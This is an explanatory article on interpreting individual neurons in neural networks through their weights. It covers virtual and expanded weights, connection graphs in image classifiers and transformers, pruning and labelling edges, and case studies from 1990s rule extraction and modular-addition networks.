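# Explaining individual neurons in neural networks through their weighted connections

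## What is a neuron, and what are its connections?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units, called neurons, and numbers, called weights, that set how strongly each unit affects the next ones. Training adjusts the weights automatically until the network performs its task, and nobody decides in advance what any single neuron will do. Interpretability researchers try to work that out afterwards. One method explains a neuron through its weighted connections by identifying which earlier units raise or lower its value and which later units or outputs it raises or lowers.

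Researchers inspected single neurons long before they read connections systematically. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount how researchers in the mid-2010s went through the neurons of text-processing networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that individual neurons, and even individual weights, were worth serious study, and they studied both in the image classifier InceptionV1. A continuing difficulty for this approach is that many neurons respond to several unrelated things through the same set of connections.

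### The formula

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a nonlinear function:

activation = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of inputs, w the list of weights, b the bias and σ the nonlinear function. The dot product w · x multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results. The total before σ is applied, w · x + b, is the neuron's pre-activation. A common choice for σ is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

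In *Neuron Interpretation*, Feucht and Bau (2024) compute the output of a neuron with inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, and no bias. The products are 0.068, −0.008 and 0.606, and the third input accounts for about nine tenths of their sum, 0.666. ReLU leaves this sum unchanged. With a bias of −1, the total would be −0.334 and the activation would be zero. A second neuron in the same example has weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its total on the same inputs is about −3.02, so its activation is zero. The two neurons have the same inputs and activation function, and differ only in their weights.

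The nonlinear function is also the reason it makes sense to explain individual neurons. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a network without one, which multiplies its input by a matrix W₁ and then by a matrix W₂. The intermediate values could be rotated with a matrix O and rotated back before W₂ without changing the output, so there is nothing special about the individual coordinates. When σ acts on each coordinate separately, undoing the rotation before W₂ no longer restores the original output. Researchers call such a set of coordinates a privileged basis. It makes single neurons more likely to mean something on their own, but does not guarantee it.

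### Neurons in image networks

Convolutional networks, the classic design for images, apply the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position of the image. This produces a map of values, one for each position, called a channel. Feucht and Bau point out that some researchers use "neuron" only for a single position in the map, while most of the papers they discuss use it for the whole filter. The neurons that Olah and colleagues describe in InceptionV1 are whole filters.

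A connection between two channels is therefore a small grid of numbers. In a 5×5 convolution, the grid has 25 weights, one for each relative position. A positive weight means that the earlier neuron excites the later one when it fires at that position, and a negative weight means that it inhibits it. When Olah and colleagues looked at the grid between an early curve detector and a more sophisticated one for the same orientation, they found strong positive weights arranged in the shape of the curve. Many InceptionV1 neurons sit behind an extra layer that first reduces the number of channels, so the researchers made a small approximation by multiplying the two sets of weights together and ignoring the ReLU in between.

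### Neurons in language models

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. Attention layers then move information between token positions, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process each position separately. The neurons are in the MLP layers.

What connects all these layers is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. At each token position there is one running vector. A layer reads from it by taking dot products with it, and writes to it by adding a vector of its own:

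stream after layer L = embedding + sum of the attention and MLP outputs up to layer L

Whatever a layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer adds the opposite. At the end, the model multiplies the stream by a matrix called the unembedding to get a score for every possible next token. Layer normalisation rescales the stream before each layer. Most analyses of the weights either leave it out or fold it into the neighbouring weights, and folding it in is exact only up to a factor that changes with the input.

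The residual stream has few dimensions for the amount of information it carries. Elhage and colleagues put its width at hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, and a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Each layer adds its output to the stream, so a neuron can affect any later layer directly. The product of the neuron's output weights and the later layer's input weights, called a virtual weight, measures how strongly. The stream has no privileged basis, so a single coordinate has no particular meaning. An input weight in an image network connects to a particular earlier neuron, which somebody may already have identified, but an input weight in a transformer connects only to one of these coordinates. Interpreting a transformer neuron's input weights therefore requires treating the whole weight vector as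 a direction and finding what else lies along it.

In a plain MLP layer, each neuron has an input vector w_in and an output vector w_out. The neuron's activation is σ(w_in · x), where x is the stream, and the neuron adds activation × w_out to the stream. Ferrando and colleagues write the layer's output as the sum of these terms, one for each neuron, so each neuron's contribution can be discussed separately.

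Most recent models use a gated version instead, which goes back to Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*. It gives each neuron a second input vector. In the variant called SwiGLU,

activation = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

and the neuron again adds activation × w_out to the stream. Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU: almost the identity for large positive numbers, almost zero for large negative ones, with a shallow dip below zero in between. GEGLU, the other common variant, puts the similar function GELU in its place. To keep the comparison fair, Shazeer cut the number of neurons per layer from 3,072 to 2,048, since each now had three weight vectors. After full training the error on held-out text, measured as log-perplexity, was 1.677 with ReLU, 1.636 with SwiGLU and 1.633 with GEGLU. He had no explanation for the gain and credited it to "divine benevolence". *Dependency-Aware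 Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024) gives the usual names for the three matrices that hold these vectors: gate projection, up projection (w_in) and down projection (w_out).

The activation of a gated neuron can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Suppose w_gate · x is 2 and w_in · x is 3. Swish(2) is about 1.76, so the activation is about 5.3. If w_in · x is −3 instead, the activation is about −5.3, and the neuron subtracts its output vector from the stream. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, found that even the dip in Swish below zero can matter. If w_gate · x is −1 and w_in · x is 3, the activation is about −0.8; with ReLU in place of Swish, it would be zero. They also note that reversing the signs of both w_in and w_out leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged.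 So you can't tell from a gated neuron's output vector alone whether it promotes a word or suppresses it, because that depends on the sign of the activation, and hence on the input side.

### Explaining a neuron by examples or by weights

The older way to explain a neuron is to find the inputs that activate it most, either by constructing them or by searching a dataset. Feucht and Bau trace the first method to Dumitru Erhan, who in 2009 started from an arbitrary image and adjusted it step by step to push one neuron's activation as high as possible, while holding the overall size of the image constant. In a network for handwritten digits, this produced lines and curves in particular places for early neurons and whole digits for late ones. Gerstner and Schütze used the second method, searching 20 million tokens from the training text of OLMo-7B, an open language model, for the passages where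 a neuron's activation was most positive or most negative.

Dataset examples show a neuron's real behaviour, but only on the inputs someone has tested. The neuron may also respond to something missing from the sample. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments, including dataset examples, that certain InceptionV1 neurons detect curves, but they still could not rule out that some other, rare stimulus also activates these neurons.

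The alternative is to read the weights. After training they are the same for every input, so a true statement about them also covers untested inputs. Reading them also takes little compute. Gerstner and Schütze classified all the MLP neurons of 12 models by comparing the directions of each neuron's three vectors, without running any text through the models. An earlier scheme that they cite covered only 1–5% of neurons.

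A neuron's weights don't show which inputs actually occur. For example, in one OLMo-7B neuron that Gerstner and Schütze studied, the gate and input vectors point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.72 (1 would mean the same direction, −1 the exact opposite). If the stream pointed in random directions, its dot products with the two vectors would share a sign only about a quarter of the time, so the activation would mostly be negative. But on real text the activation is often positive, which surprised the researchers.

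A large positive weight from a unit also explains little until one knows what that unit represents, and people often learn that from examples. Olah and colleagues say that weights become meaningful once one understands the features they connect. A purely weight-based explanation of a neuron therefore has to start from something whose meaning is already known, such as the pixels of an image or the tokens of a vocabulary.

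### Features and polysemantic neurons

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle. Olah and colleagues identify features with directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. A single neuron is the special case in which one neuron has all the weight. For Barez and colleagues, a feature can also be a geometric structure other than a direction, but they require that it affect what the network does.

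A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. The standard example is the InceptionV1 neuron 4e:55, which fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. When Olah and colleagues generated images to excite the neuron, they got whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. These have nothing evident in common, which suggests that the neuron isn't responding to some subtle property they share.

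Superposition is the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons. The hypothesis is that a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. For example, two neurons can represent three features with directions 120 degrees apart. The features then interfere with each other, but this does little harm if they rarely occur together. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that neurons can be polysemantic even in networks where superposition is impossible.

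A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned features from a long list. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the total strength of the features, so most features are zero on any given input. Bricken and colleagues used one to decompose the activations of 512 neurons in a small language model into 4,096 features, most of which they found easier to interpret than the neurons.

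### What makes a neuron fire, and what its firing does

An explanation of a neuron can describe what makes it fire or how its firing affects the rest of the network, and it is easy to mistake an explanation of one for an explanation of both. Top-activating examples and input weights help show what makes the neuron fire. Finding its effects requires the output weights, or an experiment that changes the activation and observes the result. Feucht and Bau describe such an experiment on a scene-classification network, where switching off a single unit that responded to snow lowered the accuracy for "ski resort" by 9–10%.

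Sometimes a neuron promotes the same word it responds to. One OLMo-7B neuron in the study by Gerstner and Schütze fires when the residual stream already points towards "review" as the next word, and strengthens that prediction. Another fires when words such as "today" or "nowadays" are plausible continuations and "these" is not yet among the predictions. It then promotes "these", presumably because "these days" would fit. Someone who saw only the passages that activate this neuron might well call it a neuron for the present time, and would miss that it promotes "these" in particular.

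Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic only if it has a high activation for two distinct concepts and changing that activation alters the network's behaviour with respect to both. A neuron that fired for cats and cars, but whose firing affected only how the network handles cars, would not qualify.

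## How are a neuron's connections turned into a graph?

In a connection graph, the nodes are units and the edges are weights or numbers computed from weights. Every edge runs from an earlier unit to a later one. It is positive if the earlier unit raises the later unit's pre-activation and negative if the earlier unit lowers it. To build such a graph around a neuron, researchers choose the nodes, compute the edges, discard most of the edges and label what remains.

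Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) describe in *Visualizing Weights* how they turned neurons' connections into a graph for the image classifier InceptionV1. They compare the task with neuroscience, where a connectome (a wiring diagram of a brain) shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly or whether a connection excites or inhibits. Anyone with a copy of an artificial network has all of this information. Even so, Voss and colleagues found that researchers rarely looked at individual weights beyond a network's first layer. First-layer weights connect directly to the colours of the image and are easy to show as pictures.

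### Edges between adjacent layers

In a fully connected layer, each neuron is a node. The edge between two neurons in adjacent layers is the weight by which the later neuron multiplies the earlier one's activation.

In a convolutional network, the nodes are channels. The weights between two layers form an array with four axes: horizontal offset, vertical offset, input channel and output channel. Each pair of input and output channels is therefore linked by a small grid of weights. The grid works well as a picture, but ranking the edges requires a single number for each grid. The largest absolute weight is a better choice than the sum, because positive and negative weights can cancel in a sum. For example, a grid with positive weights in its left half and equally large negative weights in its right half adds up to zero, yet the earlier neuron strongly excites the later one when it fires only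 on the left.

### Expanded weights

Sometimes the informative connection is between neurons that are several layers apart. Voss and colleagues compute an expanded weight for such a pair by multiplying the weight matrices of the layers in between, usually ignoring the nonlinear functions. This multiplies the weights along each route from one neuron to the other and adds the products. For example, suppose neuron A connects to B₁ with weight 2 and to B₂ with weight 1, and B₁ and B₂ connect to neuron C with weights 1.5 and −1. The expanded weight from A to C is 2 × 1.5 + 1 × (−1) = 2.

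The researchers replace each nonlinear operation with the closest linear one, then use software to compute a gradient, which is the change in the later neuron per unit of change in the earlier one. This doesn't require knowing how the software stores the weights.

Expanded weights can reveal a simpler pattern than the weights between adjacent layers. The InceptionV1 neuron mixed3b 208 detects black-and-white regions in the centre of its field of view. Its strongest inputs from the previous layer are several neurons that distinguish black and white from colour. Voss and colleagues expanded the weights one layer further back and found that these inputs together test for the absence of colour in the centre. They also use expanded weights to skip InceptionV1's channel-reducing layers, which often contain polysemantic neurons because they compress so much information.

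Ignoring the nonlinear functions can also make a real connection disappear. InceptionV1 has neurons that detect boundaries between fine and coarse texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. In a simplified version, let L and R be the amounts of fine texture on the left and right, and let two intermediate neurons compute ReLU(L − R) and ReLU(R − L). The boundary detector adds their outputs to get |L − R|, so it responds strongly to fine texture on the left when there is none on the right. But L affects the detector through one intermediate neuron with weight 1 and through the other with weight −1, so the expanded weight is zero. Voss and colleagues found this cancellation in the boundary detector mixed3b 345. They suggest using the gradient between the two neurons on a particular image, or the largest such gradient that any image can produce.

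### Virtual weights

In a transformer, the coordinates of the residual stream make poor nodes, since they have no particular meaning. The nodes are usually the MLP neurons, the input tokens and the output tokens. The edges between them follow from the fact that layers add their outputs to the stream, as Elhage and colleagues describe. Leaving out normalisation, the stream x that a later neuron j reads is

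x = embedding + attention outputs + Σᵢ aᵢ w_out,i + MLP biases

where the sum is over all neurons i in earlier layers and aᵢ is the activation of neuron i. Neuron j takes the dot product of x with its input weights. Since the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, its pre-activation includes one separate term for each earlier neuron:

aᵢ × (w_out,i · w_in,j)

The part in brackets is the virtual weight. It depends only on the two neurons' weights and is the same for every input.

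Suppose the stream has three dimensions, an earlier neuron writes (2, 0, 1), and a later one reads (1, −1, 3). The virtual weight is 2 × 1 + 0 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 5. If the earlier neuron's activation is 0.4 on some input, it contributes 0.4 × 5 = 2 to the later neuron's pre-activation. If its activation is 0, it contributes nothing, whatever the virtual weight. Even with a contribution of 2, the later neuron may not fire, because other contributions and the bias may add up to less than −2.

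A virtual weight does not depend on the choice of coordinates, because rotating the stream, along with every vector that reads from or writes to it, leaves these dot products unchanged. Unlike an expanded weight, a virtual weight covers only the direct path between two neurons, even if they are many layers apart, so it doesn't pass through any other neuron's nonlinear function. If the earlier neuron also acts on the later one through a neuron in between, the graph shows this as two more edges.

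### Edges to tokens and through attention

The same derivation gives edges to and from tokens. The dot product of a token's embedding with w_in measures how much the token raises or lowers the neuron's pre-activation at that token's position. The dot product of w_out with a token's column of the unembedding measures how much the neuron raises or lowers that token's score. For a neuron in the last MLP layer, this is its whole effect on the scores, apart from normalisation. A neuron in an earlier layer can also affect the output through later layers, which its edges to output tokens don't include.

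Connections between different positions in the text go through attention heads. A head assigns each earlier position, and the current one, an attention score between 0 and 1. At each of these positions, it reads the stream with a matrix W_V, which shrinks it to a short vector (often 64 or 128 dimensions). It adds these vectors up in proportion to the attention scores and writes the result back through a matrix W_O. Elhage and colleagues multiply the two matrices into one output-value matrix, W_OV = W_O W_V, which describes what happens to information when the head moves it. In a model with one attention layer, a token with embedding e at position s then contributes

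A(t, s) × (w_in · W_OV e)

to a neuron at position t, where A(t, s) is the attention score. If the part in brackets is 3, the token contributes 2.1 when the attention score is 0.7 and 0.3 when it is 0.1. In a deeper model, an earlier neuron's w_out can take the place of e, which gives an edge from a neuron at one position to a neuron at another.

Elhage and colleagues compare these edges with a convolution in an image network, where the weights between two neurons depend on their relative position. In a transformer, the weights depend on which attention head carries the information. A head that always attends to the previous token works exactly like the entry for that position in a convolutional grid.

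### What a fixed graph leaves out

Attention scores depend on the text, so a graph of fixed weights shows what a head would pass on but not when it does so. To handle this, Elhage and colleagues imagine running the model twice on the same text. The first run records the attention scores, and the second uses them as constants. In a model with only attention layers, the output of the second run is then a linear function of the tokens. However, this function describes the model's behavior only on that text, and it doesn't explain how the model computed the scores.

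Neurons can also affect the attention scores, and *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) computes an edge for one such effect. Many heads place most of their attention on a marker at the beginning of the text when they have nothing useful to move. In GPT-2 medium, a typical head passes on about 19 times less from this marker than from the average other token, so attending to the marker mostly switches the head off. An attention score depends on the product of a query and a key, so the paper scores each pair of neuron and head by multiplying the neuron's output weights by the head's query matrix and taking the dot product with the marker's key. The researchers tested the highest-scoring neuron in layer 4 for one head in the next layer. When they deleted a positive contribution of the neuron from that head's input, the head paid less attention to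 the marker and its output grew. A graph with only output-value edges would have missed this connection.

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the stream's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and then rescales and shifts each coordinate by learned amounts. Folding every step except the division into the neighbouring weights can change an edge considerably. In the example above, the earlier neuron's output (2, 0, 1) has a mean of 1. Subtracting the mean leaves (1, −1, 0), whose dot product with (1, −1, 3) is 2, so the edge drops from 5 to 2 before the learned rescaling is applied.

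The normalisation divisor varies with the input, but it scales all direct edges into a neuron at a given position equally, so their order stays the same. A path that also passes through an attention head is normalised again, with a different divisor, which is why Elhage and colleagues warn that paths through different sets of layers aren't easy to compare.

Some neurons may work through the division in the final normalisation. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium with the 15th-largest weights in the model, but with almost no preference among output tokens. When they fixed its activation at higher values, the final normalisation divided by a much larger number. This made the model less certain of its predictions but barely changed the ranking of the correct next token. Judging by its edges to output tokens, the neuron would seem to do very little. They also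 found cases where raising its activation made the model more certain, so their account of it may be incomplete.

Edges into gated neurons are harder to interpret because each earlier neuron has one virtual weight to the later neuron's w_gate and another to its w_in, and the two sides multiply. Suppose an earlier neuron adds 2 to w_in · x without changing w_gate · x. If w_gate · x is 2, the later neuron's activation rises by about 3.5; if it is −5, the activation falls by about 0.07. The value of w_gate · x depends on everything else in the stream, so the earlier neuron's effect can't be read from either virtual weight alone. The signs are also partly arbitrary, since reversing both w_in and w_out reverses every edge computed from them without changing the neuron's behaviour. An edge into w_in therefore has to be interpreted together with the edges out of the neuron.

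### Fixed graphs and graphs for one input

A neuron's connections can be turned into a fixed graph, which has weights as its edges and is the same for every input. They can also be turned into a graph for a single input, with contributions as edges, which shows only what was active on that input. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) writes each edge as the product of an activation, which depends on the input, and a dot product, which does not. The paper does this for the hidden units of transcoders, which are added networks trained to imitate MLP layers. The same split holds for ordinary neurons.

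Another method multiplies the earlier neuron's activation by a gradient. For the direct path, the gradient is the virtual weight, so the two methods agree. They can differ when the gradient includes indirect paths. Suppose the earlier neuron in the example above, with its virtual weight of 5, also excites an intermediate ReLU neuron with weight 1, which connects to the later neuron with weight −4. If the intermediate neuron is active, the gradient is 5 + 1 × (−4) = 1, and when the earlier neuron's activation is 0.4, the edge is 0.4. If the intermediate neuron is inactive, the indirect path contributes nothing and the edge is 2. Golimblevskaia and colleagues describe a version that holds attention scores, normalisation and activation functions at their values on the given input, which makes the calculation linear. Relevance propagation, which divides an output score among earlier units layer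 by layer, also produces edges for one input.

A fixed graph covers untested inputs as well as tested ones, but it includes connections that no realistic input will use. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) say that avoiding such misleading weights was their main reason for studying graphs of single examples. However, a graph built on one sentence may be of little use for understanding the next.

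### How many edges are there?

The small version of GPT-2 has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 neurons in total, along with 12 attention heads per layer and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, according to the dimensions that Gurnee and colleagues list. The number of possible edges follows by arithmetic:

| Edge | Fixed part | What varies with the input | Number in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|
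| Neuron to later neuron, direct | w_out · w_in | Activation | 623 million |
| Input token to neuron, same position | e · w_in | Whether the token is there | 1.85 billion |
| Neuron to output token | w_out · token's unembedding column | Activation | 1.85 billion |
| Neuron to later neuron, through one head | w_in · W_OV w_out | Activation and attention score | 32 billion |

The count in the first row comes from 66 pairs of different layers, each with 3,072 × 3,072 pairs of neurons. GPT-2 medium, with 24 layers of 4,096 neurons, has about 4.6 billion edges of this kind.

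Two layers in GPT-2 small have about 9.4 million virtual weights between them, which the model does not store separately. Only 4.7 million input and output weights determine them all, because every connection passes through a residual stream of 768 dimensions. Training therefore can't set each virtual weight independently, and some will be side effects of others. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) lists every virtual weight for a one-layer transformer, with tokens, positions and the hidden units of a transcoder as nodes. The model's 2.9 million parameters became about 331 million virtual weights.

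### Which edges to keep

A single neuron in GPT-2 small has 33,792 direct edges to neurons in other layers, far too many to read. The simplest rule is to rank the edges by absolute size and keep the top k. Voss and colleagues generally looked at the largest weights, and for the black-and-white detector they show five neurons from the layer before and eighteen expanded weights from the layer before that. The resulting graph is always readable, but the cut-off is arbitrary, and the largest edge left out may be almost as large as the smallest one kept.

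A fixed threshold keeps every edge above a certain size, so a neuron with few strong connections gets a small graph and a neuron with many gets a large one. A fixed threshold only makes sense if edge sizes are comparable across neurons, and often they aren't. For example, doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias and halving its output weights doubles every edge into the neuron and halves every edge out of it, but the network still computes exactly the same function. This affects the top-k rule too, because a source with small output weights and large activations will rank too low. Multiplying each edge by the typical activation of its source corrects for this, but requires running the model on data.

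The third option is to keep statistical outliers. Each edge gets a z-score, the number of standard deviations between it and the mean of comparable edges, and only edges beyond a cut-off are kept. Golimblevskaia and colleagues use cut-offs between 3 and 4.5 for transcoder units. This method adjusts to the scale of the edges in each group, but the edges it keeps aren't necessarily meaningful. If a neuron's 33,792 direct edges were normally distributed, with no special connections among them, about 90 would still be more than three standard deviations from the mean, and about two would be more than four.

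All of these rules assume that large weights matter more than small ones. Turner and colleagues tested this on their one-layer model. They estimated how much the model's predictions would change without each virtual weight, averaged over about 537 million tokens of training text, and removed the weights with the smallest estimated effect first. Removing 70% of the virtual weights in this order raised the error on held-out text by only about 0.01 nats (the unit of log-perplexity), and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Removing weights in order of size, smallest first, raised the error far more at every level of pruning.

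The sizes of virtual weights don't separate the important ones from the rest. For the token "IN", the median virtual weight to an output token was about a third as large as the largest one, while the median effect on the predictions was 10,000 times smaller than the largest. The largest weight promoted "utions" as the next token, which never follows "IN" in the training text. This is good evidence against relying on size alone, although it comes from a very small model and from edges between tokens rather than neurons. Measuring effects also requires a great deal of data, which gives up one of the main advantages of reading weights.

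Pruning by effect didn't produce a readable graph either. When Turner and colleagues kept only 1% of the virtual weights, the model performed much worse, even though that was still roughly as many weights as the original model had parameters.

Small edges can also matter in combination. A thousand sources with an activation of 1 and positive edges of 0.01 contribute 10 in total, twice as much as one source with the same activation and an edge of 5. If the signs are random, the total typically has a magnitude of only about 0.3. Voss and colleagues say they don't know how much of a neuron's behaviour comes from this long tail of small weights, but they suspect it may be important for polysemantic neurons. They hoped that networks with fewer connections would help. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, by Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, has since described language models trained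 so that most of their weights are zero.

Another way to shrink the graph is to group edges instead of deleting them. Voss and colleagues use non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of weights by combining a few patterns. When they applied it to six neurons that detect a change from fine to coarse texture, two patterns accounted for much of the neurons' input weights. One pattern grouped earlier neurons for fine texture, and the other grouped earlier neurons for coarse texture. However, a pattern may itself combine unrelated things, and because it isn't a neuron, no activation function applies to it directly. Each neuron may also need its own set of patterns, which would make it hard to join the results into one graph.

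### Labelling the nodes

After pruning, the remaining nodes still need labels. For each neuron, Voss and colleagues generate an image that strongly excites it and use that image as the node's label. They compare labeling the nodes to reverse-engineering a computer program, where the analyst has to name the values stored in memory.

Voss and colleagues can also generate an image for a combination of neurons. For a neuron that detects cars, they used the input weights at each position of the grid to generate an image for that position. The images showed windows at the upper positions and wheels at the lower ones, so the weights are arranged like the parts of a car. They caution that this method fails when the weights at one position respond to several very different things, as in a polysemantic neuron, because a single image can't show all of them.

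In a one-layer transformer, every neuron connects directly to input tokens on one side and output tokens on the other. Tokens are already text, so the neuron's edges can be read as lists of words. In a deeper model, many of a neuron's edges lead to other neurons, and someone has to label those neurons before the edges can be read. Elhage and colleagues found this labeling difficult. The main exception was a group of neurons about 5% of the way through the model, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

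## How well have the weights explained neurons in small networks and image classifiers?

Neurons are easiest to label when a network's units have names before training starts. In the early 1990s, researchers built such networks and turned the trained neurons back into written rules. Neurons in a network trained on arithmetic are also fairly easy to label, because mathematicians already know ways to solve the task. In the image classifier InceptionV1, researchers had to work out almost every label themselves.

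### If-then rules from the 1990s

Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, built a network from if-then rules written by experts. Most units stood for a condition or a conclusion in the rules. They gave large weights to connections that matched a rule and added other connections with small weights so that training could correct mistakes in the rules. After training, they wanted to extract the corrected rules from the network.

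The neurons in these networks produced outputs close to 1 when their pre-activation was positive and close to 0 when it was negative. If every unit is either on or off, a connection passes on its whole weight or nothing. Each neuron is then a yes-or-no rule, and explaining it means finding the input combinations that turn it on.

The obvious way is to search through all the combinations, but their number doubles with every added connection. Even a restricted search produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for one network. Towell and Shavlik noticed that many such rules were variations on a single pattern, such as "any three of these four inputs". Their M-of-N algorithm looks for this pattern directly:

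1. Group each neuron's connections by weight, merging the two closest groups again and again until no two are closer than 0.25.
2. Replace each weight with the average of its group.
3. Remove any group that can't change whether the neuron is on, or that makes no difference on any training example.
4. Keep the weights fixed and retrain the biases.
5. Write each neuron as a rule in which a weighted count of the active inputs must exceed a threshold.
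6. Where possible, simplify the rule so that it no longer needs weights or a threshold.

For example, suppose a neuron has a bias of −10 and five inputs, with weights 6.1, 6.0, 5.9, 1.1 and 0.9. The first two steps produce a group of three weights of 6.0 and a group of two weights of 1.0. If only one of the three large inputs is on, the pre-activation is at most 6 + 2 − 10 = −2. If two are on, it is at least 12 − 10 = 2. The small inputs never change the sign of the pre-activation, so step 3 removes them. The bias needs no adjustment, and the resulting rule is "at least two of three".

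With five small inputs instead of two, the algorithm could not remove them so easily, because all five together with one large input would give 6 + 5 − 10 = 1 and turn the neuron on.

Some neurons need more than one rule. In an example from the paper, a neuron has four inputs with weight 5.1 and three with weight 3.5, and it is on when the weights of the inputs that are on total more than 10. This happens if two of the first four inputs are on, if one of the first four and two of the other three are on, or if all of the other three are on.

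Towell and Shavlik tested the algorithm on two problems from molecular biology. One was to recognise promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts to read a gene. The algorithm reduced a network of about 3,000 connections to nine rules. One rule requires at least three out of five particular nucleotides (the letters of the DNA code) in a region about 35 positions before the gene. The experts' rules had required every nucleotide in a pattern to match, and before training they recognised none of the promoters in the dataset. The researchers call some of the extracted rules "somewhat murky", since they still contain weights.

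They measured faithfulness, which they call fidelity, as the share of training examples on which the rules and the network gave the same answer. It was 99% for promoters and 93% for the other problem, finding the boundaries between the parts of a gene that a cell keeps and the parts it cuts out. On the examples that the network got wrong, however, the rules agreed with it only 10% and 31% of the time, respectively. The network made few mistakes on the training examples, so both figures come from a small number of cases. Still, the rules seem to explain the network's correct answers much better than its errors.

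The small weights that the algorithm removes may be the reason. Towell and Shavlik also tested the algorithm on artificial problems whose correct rules they knew. In all but one of the comparisons they plot, the extracted rules needed fewer training examples than the network to classify every case correctly. They blame the network's errors on accidental correlations among connections with low weights. Removing these connections improves the classifier but explains the network less well, because the connections did affect its answers. The algorithm also retrains the biases and uses training examples to decide which groups to remove, so it doesn't rely on the weights alone.

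The method worked mainly because the units already had names. Towell and Shavlik assume that training doesn't change what a unit stands for, and they warn that the rules become hard to understand if the meaning does change. They contrast their results with those of Saito and Nakano, whose 1988 network for medical diagnosis had unnamed hidden units. Saito and Nakano wrote rules that linked inputs directly to outputs, with at most four conditions each, and still got more than 400 rules for one of the 23 outputs.

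The neurons were also unusually easy to explain, because each input was either 0 or 1 and a few large weights determined the output in most cases. Neither is true of a typical neuron in a modern network.

### Networks that add numbers

Modular addition adds two numbers, a and b, and takes the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. On a 12-hour clock, for example, p is 12 and 8 + 7 = 3, because the sum starts again from zero when it reaches 12.

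Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, trained small two-layer networks on this task. The network has a separate input for every possible value of a and every possible value of b, so each neuron has one weight per number. A single weight doesn't mean much. But if you plot a neuron's weights in order, from the weight for 0 to the weight for p − 1, they form a wave:

weight for a = cos(2πka/p + φ₁)

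weight for b = cos(2πkb/p + φ₂)

Here k is the neuron's frequency, the number of times the wave repeats between 0 and p, and φ₁ and φ₂ shift the two waves left or right. Each neuron has the same frequency for both inputs.

The neuron's pre-activation is the sum of the two cosines. Gromov's networks square it, which produces a product of the two cosines. Writing A and B for the two expressions in brackets, a standard identity gives

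2 cos A cos B = cos(A + B) + cos(A − B)

The first term on the right depends on a and b only through their sum, because A + B = 2πk(a + b)/p + φ₁ + φ₂. The term also repeats every p steps, so it has the same value for a + b as for the remainder when a + b is divided by p. One neuron with two wave-shaped sets of weights can therefore compute something about the answer.

The neuron's output weights are another wave of the same frequency, shifted by φ₁ + φ₂. Multiplying the two waves gives each possible answer c a score that includes a term proportional to cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). This term is largest when c is the correct answer. The other terms depend on the neuron's shifts and mostly cancel when the network has many neurons with different shifts.

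A single frequency doesn't separate the correct answer clearly from its neighbours. On the 12-hour clock, 8 + 7 is 3. Neurons with k = 1 give 3 a score of 1, but they also give 2 and 4 a score of 0.87. Neurons with k = 5 give 3 a score of 1 and its neighbours −0.87. The scores from the two frequencies add up to 2 for the correct answer, 0 for its neighbours, and at most 1 for any other answer.

Gromov wrote down weights of this form that solve the task without training, and found that ordinary training produces weights of the same form. This is unusually strong support for the explanation, because the explanation predicts the whole pattern of weights and not just which ones are large.

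In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues found a similar solution in a one-layer, 512-neuron transformer that added numbers modulo 113. The transformer's neurons read from the residual stream, so the waves aren't visible in the input weights themselves. The researchers applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, to the embeddings of the numbers and to the connections from neurons to answers. Only a handful of frequencies were large in either.

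They then found that for 433 of the 512 neurons, or about 85%, a formula with waves of a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's activation. When they replaced these neurons' activations with the formula's values, the network's error rose by only about 3% and its accuracy didn't change. The other 79 neurons kept their real activations, so this test doesn't show whether a similar formula would work for them.

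The task has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, so researchers can run all of them. This rules out the usual concern that a neuron might also respond to an input nobody tested.

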